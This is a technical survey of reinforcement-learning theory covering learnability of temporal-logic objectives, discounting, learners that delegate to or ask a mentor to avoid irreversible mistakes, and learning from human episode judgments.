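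Much of the retaliation was brief. Of the participants whose robot had seemed to act deliberately, 45% retaliated at the first opportunity, but the rate over all three opportunities was 27.5%, which implies about 19% for the last two. Fifty participants never froze the robot, 12 froze it only at the first opportunity, and 11 froze it every time. The game lasted only ten rounds. The experiment also had no comparison group, since the robot broke its promise to everybody, so it is unknown how many people would have frozen an honest opponent. The differences between people still matter for the diameter, because a model in which people forgive after one round would fit the 12 but perhaps not the 11.

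Repeated wrongs may be harder to repair. In a study by Esterwood and Robert, people's trust in a robot could not be fully restored after three violations, even though the robot tried to repair it each time, according to *Robot*, a news item from the University of Michigan School of Information.

A literal three-strikes rule would give the product an infinite diameter, because no sequence of actions leads back from the third strike. A learner could still do well if the first two strikes carried only small penalties. Suppose there are two unmarked doors, either of which may be forbidden, and the learner is told immediately when it goes through a forbidden one. It can try each door once and then avoid any that led to a strike. If both turn out to be forbidden and there is a third unmarked door, the learner has to leave that door untried, risk its last strike, or ask somebody where the door leads.

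## Which temporal logic objectives can be learned

If the robot could return to the start after its third strike, with both the world and its own record restored, it could go through every unmarked door, learn which ones are forbidden, and begin again. Such resets remove the danger of traps, but they are not enough to make most formulas of linear temporal logic learnable. Yang and colleagues proved that a formula has a PAC guarantee covering every finite environment exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

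### Two buttons and a door

The proof uses two mirror-image worlds. Suppose a robot stands at a closed door with a green and a red button, and its goal is F open, "eventually the door is open". In one world, each press of the green button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the red button locks it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other world, the buttons' roles are swapped. In both, a robot that keeps pressing the correct button opens the door with probability 1.

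The robot knows neither p nor which world it is in, and the two worlds look the same until the door opens or locks. The probability of seeing this happen within N presses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100,000, the probability is 9.5%. A robot that has seen nothing has to guess, and switching between the buttons does not help, because any press that opens the door in one world locks it in the other. The probabilities of opening the door in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 for every policy, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both.

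In at least one of the worlds, the robot thus ends up with a bad policy with probability at least ½ · (1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the required number of presses is 1.6 million if p = 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 billion if p = 10⁻⁹. But a PAC guarantee requires N to be set in advance using only ε, δ, and the numbers of states and actions. Both worlds have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no N is large enough for every p.

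The robot in this proof may reset as often as it likes, and Yang and colleagues even let it sample any action in any state, as in a simulator. It therefore loses nothing by trying the door, but any number of tries fixed in advance may be too few. This obstacle differs from a trap such as the pump that nobody can repair, where a single try can do permanent damage.

The same construction works for every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a repeating pattern that gives one verdict if it continues forever and the opposite verdict if it breaks off in a certain way, however late. For the recurring duty G F service, the pattern is a service every day. A pump serviced every day forever satisfies the formula, but a pump whose services stop for good after any number of days violates it. In the two worlds, the daily services continue until a rare event with probability p occurs. Under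 one action, the event leads to a place where the services continue forever, and under the other, to a place where they never happen again.

A deadline for the whole task removes the difficulty. Suppose the door has to open within 1,000 steps. If p is 10⁻⁶, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.1%, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most about 0.1 percentage points. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot will soon see the door open or lock. For the general proof, Yang and colleagues run the product of the world and the automaton for H steps, give a reward for success, and apply a known PAC algorithm for episodes of fixed length.

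Permanent bans, recurring duties and promises without a deadline are not finitary. A promise to deliver within two steps of every request is not finitary either, because the robot can break it at any time in the future. Limiting the promise to the first 1,000 steps makes the formula finitary, but it then permits anything from step 1,001 on.

Yang and colleagues also tested published learning algorithms on the door problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each combination, they estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For every p, this rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. The lower bound on the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rises from 16 at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. A user who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples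 whether the learned policy is likely to be good.

### Why small errors matter

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that safety formulas have no PAC guarantee, even with resets. They traced the problem to a lack of robustness. A goal is robust if the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model is also nearly the best in the real world.

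The formula G running is not robust. Suppose a farmer owns a pump that never jams on the slow setting, and could exchange it for a used one that never works. A slightly wrong model of this situation might include a 10⁻⁶ chance per step that the slow setting jams the pump for good, and a 10⁻⁶ chance that the used pump runs forever. In the model, the farmer's own pump eventually jams with probability 1, so keeping it satisfies the formula with probability 0. Exchanging it satisfies the formula with probability 10⁻⁶ and is therefore the best policy in the model, even though in reality the farmer's own pump is certain to satisfy the formula and the used one is certain not to. More data make the model's error smaller, but any nonzero error can have this effect.

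Discounted reward is robust to such errors. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same error changes the value of always running the pump slowly from 7 to 6.99994.

Alur and colleagues conclude that long-run average reward has no PAC guarantee either, because a reward of 1 per step until the first jam and 0 afterward expresses the objective G running. This does not contradict the regret bound for UCRL2, because that bound depends on the transition probabilities through the diameter.

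They also proved that no discounted reward can replace the goal of eventually reaching a given state and work in every environment, even if the reward can depend on the full history. The designer has to choose the rewards and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. If a route that is certain to reach the goal is slow enough, discounting shrinks its reward so much that a faster, riskier route has a higher expected return.

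### Knowing how rare events can be

Telling the learner the smallest probability of any possible transition is one way to restore a PAC guarantee. If this minimum is 0.01, a transition that exists has at least a 95% chance of appearing within 299 tries, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A robot that has pressed the buttons 299 times then almost certainly knows which one opens the door. A programmer may know the minimum for a simulator, but it is harder to establish for a real pump, where a fault that occurs once in a million days is hard to rule out.

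*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run has, within T steps, entered a set of states it will never leave and visited every state in that set at least twice. This must hold for every policy that depends only on the current state of the product process. The first T steps are therefore usually enough to determine how the run will behave forever. In the door example, T is about ln(1/ε)/p. For ε = 0.05, this is about 300 steps if p = 0.01 and 3 million if p = 10⁻⁶.

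Their algorithm takes T as an input and, like UCRL2, is optimistic:

1. Build a model in which any action that the learner has tried fewer than k times in a state leads to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy for this model and follow it for T steps from the start.
3. Reset, update the model, and repeat until the policy can reach only well-tested states within T steps.

With a suitable k, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps with a clearly worse policy is at most of order S³·A·T³/ε⁴, where S is the number of states in the product process and A is the number of actions.

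In one experiment, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two squares while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. With these values, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy. In a second test problem, a much smaller k was usually enough, so the learner seems to need far less data than the formula requires.

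Someone who knows only the minimum transition probability can use it to calculate an upper limit on T:

T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^S).

On the grid, where p_min is 0.2, the formula gives a limit of about 22 billion steps, although the true T is 19. The limit is so large because it must also hold for environments where the robot reaches an important state only through 12 unlikely events in a row. So a minimum transition probability is enough for a PAC guarantee in principle, but the guarantee may be far too weak to use even for a tiny problem.

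A learner with a fixed budget can instead bound the error of its policy. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) that returns a policy and an error bound when its time runs out. The bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Regret with deadlines

The regret bound of order √K that Majumdar and colleagues proved for K episodes also relies on a minimum transition probability. The learner first uses this minimum to find out which transitions are possible. It can then identify the parts of the product process where it could satisfy the formula with certainty, and the parts from which it can no longer reach them. This replaces the original goal with the simpler one of reaching the first kind of part while avoiding the second.

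For this simpler goal, the learner again acts on the most favourable model that fits its data. If it enters a bad part, it returns to the start and continues the same episode. The episode ends when the learner reaches a good part or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a learner with a poor policy could stay in one episode forever.

The deadline for episode k is the number of steps after which, in the optimistic model, the probability of still being on the way is at most 1/√k. Even if the model is correct, the learner will therefore miss some deadlines. The expected number of misses over K episodes is at most

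1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K ≈ 2√K,

or about 200 in 10,000 episodes. The proof counts each of these as a complete failure, which adds only order √K to the regret. Errors in the model cause further misses and some bad choices in the other episodes, but Majumdar and colleagues show that their total cost is also of order √K, up to logarithmic factors.

The deadlines grow only logarithmically with the number of episodes, but they can start out enormous. The proof bounds them with nearly the same formula as T, which contains p_min^S. For ten product states, four actions, a minimum probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound on average regret stays above 1 for more than 10²⁰ episodes. No policy can fall short by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative until then. In practice the algorithm does much better than the bound suggests. In a grid world where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid certain squares,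 it converged in fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues.

### Objectives that a finite beginning nearly settles

A learner needs no information about the transition probabilities if the distant future has little effect on the score. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider objectives that give every infinite run a numerical score. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that

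any two runs with the same first H steps have scores that differ by at most ε.

Every uniformly continuous objective provably has a PAC guarantee. The learner can ignore everything after some step H and treat the task as one with episodes of fixed length. Uniform continuity is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary.

It also holds for any objective that a computer can calculate by successive approximation. The program reads the run step by step and prints estimates guaranteed to be within ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on of the true score. It prints each estimate after finitely many steps, so later steps can't move the score outside that estimate's margin of error. No program can do this for F open, because however long the door has stayed closed, the score may still turn out to be 0 or 1.

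Discounted reward machines meet the condition. In the machine for taking turns, rewards are at most 1, so the discounted rewards after step H total at most γ^H/(1 − γ). To keep this total below 0.1, H must be at least 44 for γ = 0.9 and at least 688 for γ = 0.99.

The general proof uses entire histories of length H as states, so it may require an impractical number of samples. This is allowed because the 2023 paper requires only that the number be finite, not polynomial. A designer should still use the product process.

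### What discounting changes

Discounting makes temporal logic goals learnable too, but the learner then pursues a different goal. Suppose opening the door at step t is worth γᵗ. Always pressing the correct button is then worth

γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.0001. A learner allowed a shortfall of 0.001 can therefore press any button and still meet its PAC guarantee, so the guarantee no longer establishes whether the door will ever open.

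As with the water pipe, the discounted goal can favour a different policy. Suppose the robot can either force the door, which opens it at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise jams it forever, or pick the lock, which works with probability 0.01 per step. Picking the lock is better for the formula F open because it eventually succeeds with probability 1. But with γ = 0.99, forcing the door has value 0.79 and picking the lock only 0.50. Picking the lock has the higher value only when γ exceeds 0.9975. If it worked with probability 0.0001 per step, γ would have to exceed 0.999975.

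Yang and colleagues (2023) prove a PAC guarantee for one of the LTL methods with adjustable parameters. The guarantee holds at any fixed setting of those parameters, and they say the same kind of proof works for several of the other methods. But the guarantee is for the discounted goal, and the learner still does not know which settings give the right policy for the original formula.

Another of their examples is a discounted temporal logic by Littman and colleagues (2017), in which operators such as "always" expire at random. If a ban on entering a room expires with probability 0.001 per step, it lasts 1,000 steps on average. That may suit a temporary rule, but it is the wrong preference for a promise that people expect the robot to keep permanently, even if the robot learns it reliably. Perez and colleagues also warn that discounted versions of LTL differ significantly in meaning from the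 original.

### Convergence in the limit

A learner that keeps the original formula and doesn't know the transition probabilities can still converge in the limit. Alur and colleagues had left open whether a reward machine with long-run average reward can express every LTL goal, and whether any algorithm converges for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le and colleagues, shows that both are possible.

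Alur and colleagues had already shown that a reward machine that reads only events, such as "service", cannot express G F service in every environment. Services can be so rare that they hardly affect the average reward, even though they never stop. The machine then gives about the same average reward as it would with no services, and may give more to a risky policy that satisfies the formula less often. Le and colleagues' machine also reads the states and actions.

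Suppose a robot can stay in the house or walk to the pump, which it services whenever it arrives. A reward of 1 for every step in either place would not work, because the robot could get the maximum reward by staying in the house. Le and colleagues therefore fix one routine that satisfies the formula, in this case walking back and forth between the house and the pump. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the robot departs from the routine, and 0 from then on. A robot that services the pump every third day would also satisfy the formula but would receive no reward. This does not harm the best policy, because following the routine gives the maximum average reward of 1.

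Choosing such routines requires knowing which transitions are possible. If the designer doesn't know, the machine records every transition observed so far and chooses routines that fit this list. Each new transition gives the robot another chance to earn reward. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. With two world states, two automaton states and two actions, there are 16 possible transitions and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible lists. Under this construction, a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and the best achievable average reward equals the best achievable probability. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

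The translation usually produces a multichain process. In the example with known transitions, one step away from the routine ends all reward, although a robot can neglect service for years and still satisfy G F service. Convergence proofs for communicating processes do not apply here, so Le and colleagues needed a new proof.

Their algorithm works in rounds and uses a simulator. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

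γ = 1 − 1/k, ε = 1/k and δ = 1/k².

The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many fail. In the successful rounds, the policy eventually has the best average reward. A policy that earns d less per step than the best falls short in discounted value by roughly d·k when k is large, which exceeds the tolerated shortfall of 1/k. Only finitely many policies choose one fixed action in each state, so all the worse ones are ruled out once k is large enough.

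For the repairable pump, the slow setting has the better average, 0.7 against 2/3. In round 9, its discounted value exceeds the fast setting's by 0.07, which is within the tolerance of 0.11, so the algorithm may return either. In round 10, the difference of 0.103 exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so from then on every successful round returns the slow setting. For an unknown pump, nobody can tell in advance which round this will be, so Le and colleagues give no limit on the time their algorithm needs. The impossibility theorem rules out any limit that depends only on the size of the problem.

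*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses a similar series of shrinking failure probabilities for the goal of reaching some state. Its algorithm learns the goal directly, in stages. Each stage has a PAC guarantee based on the learner's current estimates of the relevant parameters. With probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies after some stage.

The table lists what each result requires. The learner can return to the start in all of them, including the impossibility result.

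| Objective | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary LTL formula | Nothing | PAC | Yang and colleagues, 2021 |
| Any other LTL formula | Nothing | No PAC guarantee | Yang and colleagues, 2021 |
| Any LTL formula | Nothing | Convergence in the limit | Le and colleagues |
| Any LTL formula | An upper limit on the ε-recurrence time | PAC | Perez and colleagues |
| Any LTL formula | A minimum transition probability | Regret of order √K over K episodes | Majumdar and colleagues |
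| Long-run average reward | Nothing | No PAC guarantee | Alur and colleagues |
| Long-run average reward | Nothing | Convergence in the limit | Le and colleagues |
| Discounted reward machine or discounted temporal logic | Nothing | PAC, for the discounted goal | Yang and colleagues, 2023 |

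## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

Every guarantee in the table depends on resets. Without them, no algorithm has sublinear regret in both the good and the bad world when an untried action has permanent effects. Asking a mentor who knows the action's effect would tell the learner which world it is in. But a mentor who answered at every step would be doing the learner's job, so a useful learner must ask less and less often while still avoiding traps.

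### Delegating doubtful actions

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved that this is possible in a finite setting. At each step, the learner either acts or delegates to the mentor, who acts in its place. After delegating, it sees the mentor's action and the next state. The learner knows the rewards and has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes the transition probabilities and the mentor's habits.

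The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value.
- With probability greater than some ε > 0, the mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run.

These conditions are easy to meet when nothing is dangerous. With ten slot machines, a mentor who picks one at random meets both if ε is below 1/10. Always delegating to this mentor would give linear regret, so the learner has to find the best actions itself while relying on the mentor for safety.

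The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis and find the best policy for it.
2. At each step, take the action that this policy recommends if the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise delegate.
3. After each step, update the beliefs and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

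The mentor never takes a ruinous action, so an action that passes the test in step 2 is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list.

In the example with two worlds, suppose the mentor always plays safe in the bad world but takes the other action 10% of the time in the good world. Playing safe for a few steps in the good world loses little reward, because the other action remains available. The learner starts with even odds. Whenever it follows the policy for the good world, it delegates to the mentor, who would never take the other action in the bad world. If the mentor takes that action, the learner knows that it is in the good world. Each time the mentor plays safe instead, the odds of the good world fall by a factor of 0.9. With η = 0.01, the learner discards the good world after the mentor has played safe 44 times. In the bad world, the learner never enters the trap. In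 the good world, it wrongly discards the good world with probability 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 1%, and then misses half the available reward forever.

The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The learner delegates only when the remaining hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do, so the mentor's choice reduces the learner's uncertainty by at least order ηε on average. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

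Kosoy compares the learner with the best policy from the same starting state. If H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, the regret is at most of order H^(3/4), and the learner delegates about H^(1/4) times. For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring other factors, the regret bound is about 32,000 and the number of delegations is about 32. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which alone raises the bound to a million, the most that any policy could earn at this horizon.

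The guarantee holds only for a horizon chosen in advance, because the threshold η and the length of the intervals depend on it. In the example, a learner with η fixed at 0.01 has a 1% chance of losing 0.5 per step in the good world, so its expected loss stays at about 0.005 per step however long it runs. For the average loss to approach zero, η must shrink as the horizon grows, so a learner built for a longer run asks more questions before it rejects a hypothesis. The sublinear bound therefore applies to a series of learners, one for each horizon, rather than to a single learner that keeps improving.

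A mentor can also help without choosing any actions. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and receives a roll-out, a sample of what happens when this policy runs from the current state. A farmer whose pump can't be repaired if it breaks might ask the manufacturer to run an identical one on the fast setting. The manufacturer needs a simulator or a spare pump, but doesn't need to know which setting is wiser. In a large class of multichain processes, the learner's "active regret" (the paper's term) over T steps is of order √T, and the learner requests only about log T steps of roll-outs. For a million steps, these are 1,000 and 14, again ignoring constants.

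The roll-out bounds also contain a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that in the worst case this quantity makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs linear in T.

### Copying the mentor in familiar states

Both methods assume finitely many states, so with enough time a learner could ask for help in every state. A real robot rarely meets exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues, who described the "Heaven or Hell" problem, therefore allow infinitely many states in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, first posted in February 2025. Their learner knows nothing about the transitions, cannot reset and never observes a reward. At any step it can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current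 state.

Regret compares the learner with the mentor:

Regret(T) = E[mentor's total reward] − E[learner's total reward].

The mentor and the learner start from the same state and then act separately for T steps. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the regret grows at every step. The trapped learner could still be asymptotically optimal, because that criterion compares it only with the best it could do from its current situation.

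To need fewer questions, the learner must apply an answer from one state to similar ones. Each state is a point in a space with n dimensions, and the assumption of local generalization limits the harm from copying an answer. For catastrophes, let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding one when taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and all states s and s′,

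|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

Suppose a pump's risk of jamming permanently depends on its temperature, and L is 0.001 per degree. If the mentor ran the pump fast at 40 °C, then doing the same at 42 °C raises the probability of jamming by at most 0.002 compared with whatever the mentor would have done at 42 °C. The learner does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure distances between states.

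At each step, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. A default algorithm predicts the mentor's action.
2. The learner looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose this same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the current state is unfamiliar. The learner asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. Occasionally it also asks, at random, to correct the default algorithm.

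Even when a prediction in a familiar state is wrong, the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby state, so the mistake adds at most L·ε to the risk of catastrophe.

The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The numbers below are for a million steps and one dimension, with ε = 0.001, and leave out L and other constants.

- **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Some algorithms predict the mentor's actions with only a fixed number of mistakes, d, if they see the correct action after every step. If the learner asks at k random steps on average instead, the bound rises to d·T/k. With k = 32,000, that is about 32 mistakes for d = 1.
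- **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** The familiarity test limits the added risk from each mistake to 0.001, so 32 mistakes add at most about 0.03.
- **From few catastrophes to high reward.** The learner never observes μ, so the bound on added risk holds for every definition of catastrophe at once. "Catastrophe" can therefore mean missing any given set of good states, and the learner must be nearly as likely as the mentor to reach them. A difference of 0.03 in these probabilities can lower the expected reward by at most 0.03 per step, or about 32,000 in total. The 32 mistakes themselves add at most 32 more.

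The last reduction does not mean that avoiding one particular disaster is enough for high reward, since a robot that never moves may avoid every crash but earn no reward.

### Total risk and the number of questions

A low average risk is not enough when a mistake is permanent. With a risk of 0.001 per step, catastrophe is almost certain within a million steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore prove that the total added risk over a run goes to zero as the run's length, T, grows. The risk still accumulates during any one run, but a learner set up for a longer run uses a stricter threshold from the beginning. In one dimension, the threshold is 0.01 for 10,000 steps and 0.0001 for 100 million, and the bound on total added risk falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

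This learner also needs to know T in advance. According to Plaut and colleagues, a standard trick removes this requirement by running the algorithm for a short horizon, then restarting it with twice the horizon, and so on. This looks doubtful when mistakes are permanent. The short early runs use loose thresholds and carry the largest risks, and a catastrophe in one lasts through all the later runs. The sum of the risk bounds then no longer shrinks as the total time grows.

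The number of questions and the regret are both at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms. The exponent is always below 1, so the learner eventually asks at a vanishing share of steps, but the number of dimensions determines how soon:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Bound on total added risk | Steps until questions fall to 10% of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
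| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 | 10²² |

If each answer takes ten seconds, the mentor needs 89 hours to answer 32,000 questions and about 1,480 hours to answer 534,000. With ten dimensions, the learner's risk bound is still 0.53 after this time, and its threshold is 0.28, which is crude if each coordinate runs from 0 to 1.

The exponent is large because the learner has to cover a high-dimensional space with examples. Permanent mistakes do not seem to be the reason, since Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for infinitely many states when every error is recoverable. The learner learns only from its questions, so giving it recorded examples at the start could considerably reduce the number it has to ask.

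### What the mentor and the learner must be able to do

Kosoy's conditions are strict for a human mentor. The learner counts an action as safe if every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking it, so even a rare slip by the mentor can make a dangerous action count as safe. If the mentor falls into a trap once in 10,000 visits, a learner that wrongly expects a high reward from the trap could enter it on its first visit without delegating. In an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy calls a similar requirement unrealistic for humans. Such a requirement also rules out using the learner against disasters that the mentor cannot already avoid. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from MIRI, which supported the work, mentions a variant for such disasters.

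The theorem of Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the mentor, who need not be careful. If the mentor has a 50% chance of ruining the pump, the learner can have the same chance and still have no regret. Likewise, a timid mentor who never tries the better action in the good world leaves the learner with 0.5 per step. Kosoy's learner can do better than its mentor, but only because the mentor sometimes takes the best action.

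Another approach is to treat the mentor's answer as evidence instead of copying it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves a regret bound for a learner that buys answers from experts and learns how to correct them. The bound includes the prediction errors the learner makes before it has learned the corrections. Adding these errors to the total is reasonable when their harm is cumulative, but even one early error could be unacceptable if it is permanent.

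A mentor's behaviour must also follow a pattern that the learner can discover. Plaut and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that, in general, a learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor always avoids one. If the default algorithm makes mistakes on a fixed share of steps, the total risk is of order L·ε·T. Keeping this small requires ε to be well below 1/T, which makes almost every state unfamiliar.

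The 2025 theorem assumes that the learner knows a suitable class of policies that includes the mentor's. Even if that class is as simple as "run fast below some temperature and slowly above it", an adversary who controls the temperature can keep choosing values between those the learner is sure about, forcing a mistake each time. For such classes, the theorem also requires the next state to be somewhat random, so that an adversary cannot target the cases the learner is unsure about.

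Similar states must also be close together in the space the learner uses. On an X-ray, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based only on size puts two very different cases side by side, and the learner may copy the wrong answer. Plaut and colleagues assume the learner measures distances perfectly, and they compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They also say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

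Finally, the mentor has to be available whenever the learner meets an unfamiliar state. The learner asks less often over time, but there is no date after which the mentor can leave. A pump can run slowly until the mentor answers, but a robot surgeon may have no safe way to wait in the middle of an operation. Without an answer, the learner again faces the choice between Heaven and Hell. Plaut and colleagues suggest studying learners that draw lessons from bad but survivable experiences, as people do when they become careful about food after serious food poisoning. This would not help if the first bad experience is irreversible.

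### Asking about a remembered promise

These theorems are not about promises, but we can infer from their assumptions what a robot would need to keep one. Suppose the robot asks for help at the door of the second room before it has promised anything, and the mentor goes in. Later the robot promises to stay out and comes back to the door. If its state describes only what it sees, the distance to the earlier state is zero, so the robot treats the door as familiar and may walk in without asking. Local generalization fails here for every value of L, because two situations at distance zero differ in what people permit.

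The state must therefore include the memory. We can add a coordinate that is 1 if the robot has made a promise and 0 if it has not. The two cases differ by 1 in this coordinate, and the threshold ε is always less than 1, so the robot treats the door as unfamiliar after its promise and asks for help again.

Each new coordinate adds one to n, the number of dimensions in the bound. Going from one dimension to two raises the bound on questions in a million steps from the order of 32,000 to the order of 100,000. This overstates the effect of a single yes-or-no memory, which at most doubles the number of situations to ask about, but a memory with many possible values does add a full dimension. If the robot divides turns among five people and stores a discounted total for each, as Kumar and Yeoh propose, the number of dimensions rises from one to six and the bound rises to the order of 373,000 questions.

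A reward machine reduces the experience needed for Q-learning, but it does not reduce the number of questions to the mentor in the same way. In Q-learning, the robot can use one step to learn about every memory state, because the machine supplies the reward for each. The mentor's answer gives an action for only one memory state. If the mentor would go in when no promise has been made, the robot still doesn't know what to do when it has made one. It could ask what the mentor would do in that case, but that would be another question.

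The mentor needs the same memory as the robot. If the robot made its promise to Ben in private, a mentor who hasn't heard of it will go through the door, and the robot will follow.

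## Learning history-dependent preferences from human judgments

People can also teach the robot by judging whole episodes afterwards. Someone who watches a whole episode sees both the promise and the step through the door, so their judgment can reflect both. The robot then has to learn from a limited number of judgments how the past matters to people.

### Comparing two episodes

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study a learner that never sees a reward. In each round it chooses two policies and runs each for one episode of H steps, and a person says which episode was better. The learner has a list of d features, which are numbers φ₁(τ), …, φ_d(τ) that describe an episode τ. It assumes that the person scores an episode by a weighted sum of these features, with weights it doesn't know:

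s(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + … + w_dφ_d(τ).

The person's answers are partly random. They follow a logistic curve, so the probability of preferring τ to τ′ is

1/(1 + e^(−(s(τ) − s(τ′)))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

A feature can depend on the whole episode. For people who want Ann and Ben to take turns, the only feature needed is the number of changes from one person to the other. If its weight is 1, the order Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben scores 3 and Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben scores 1, so people prefer the first order 88% of the time.

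Regret is the difference between the best policy's expected score and the average for the learner's two policies, summed over T rounds. Ignoring logarithms and the sizes of the features and weights, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

- S·H·d·√T if the learner knows the transition probabilities;
- (√d + H² + S)·√(dT) + √(SAHT) if it does not.

The comparison policy is the best of all history-dependent policies, which are far too numerous to test one by one. Even with a single world state, two actions and 20 steps, a deterministic policy must choose an action after each of about a million possible histories, so there are about 2 to the power of a million such policies. The proof covers only policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, a much smaller set.

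The bound therefore depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of histories. This helps only if a few features are enough. With a separate feature for every possible order of 100 turns, d would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Someone also has to choose the features in advance. If the only feature counts changes, the algorithm cannot learn that people also care about equal totals, no matter how many comparisons people make.

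### One verdict per episode

It is easier to check whether a robot has folded a pile of clothes than to reward each of its movements. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, therefore give the learner a single label, success or failure, at the end of each episode. The probability of success is the logistic curve applied to a weighted sum of features. Over N episodes, the main part of their regret bound is of order

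[H·√((H + S)·S·A) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^(3/2))]·√N,

where B limits the size of the weights and κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get. For comparison, they give √(HSAN) as the best possible order when the learner sees a Markov reward at every step. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 5 features and B = 1, the factor in front of √N is about 1,700 instead of 28. The learner then needs roughly 3,700 times as many episodes to get the same bound on its average loss. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the extra factors to both the non-Markovian reward and the late feedback, so history dependence alone does not account for the whole difference.

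The factor κ is large if some outcomes are nearly certain. An episode with a score of 5 succeeds 99.3% of the time and one with a score of 6 succeeds 99.8% of the time, so it is hard to tell from the labels which is better. κ is about 150 if scores can reach 5, compared with about 5 if scores stay between −1 and 1.

The best policy can depend on the past even if the score is a plain sum of Markov rewards, because the logistic function that converts the score into a chance of success is nonlinear. Suppose a learner can either add 1 to its score for certain or take an even chance of adding 0 or 2. With a score of −3 so far, the gamble is better, giving a 16% chance of success compared with 12% for the certain gain. With a score of 1, the certain gain is better, at 88% compared with 84%. The best choice for the farmer who maximised the expected square root of total income depended on the past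 in a similar way.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, allow more general preferences than weighted sums and also prove a lower bound. They count regret in lost comparisons, so that if the best policy would win against the learner's policy 60% of the time, the loss is 0.1. In the linear case, let d_P be the number of parameters that describe the transitions and d_T the number of features that describe the preferences. Over K episodes, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

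d_P·√(HK) + d_T·√K,

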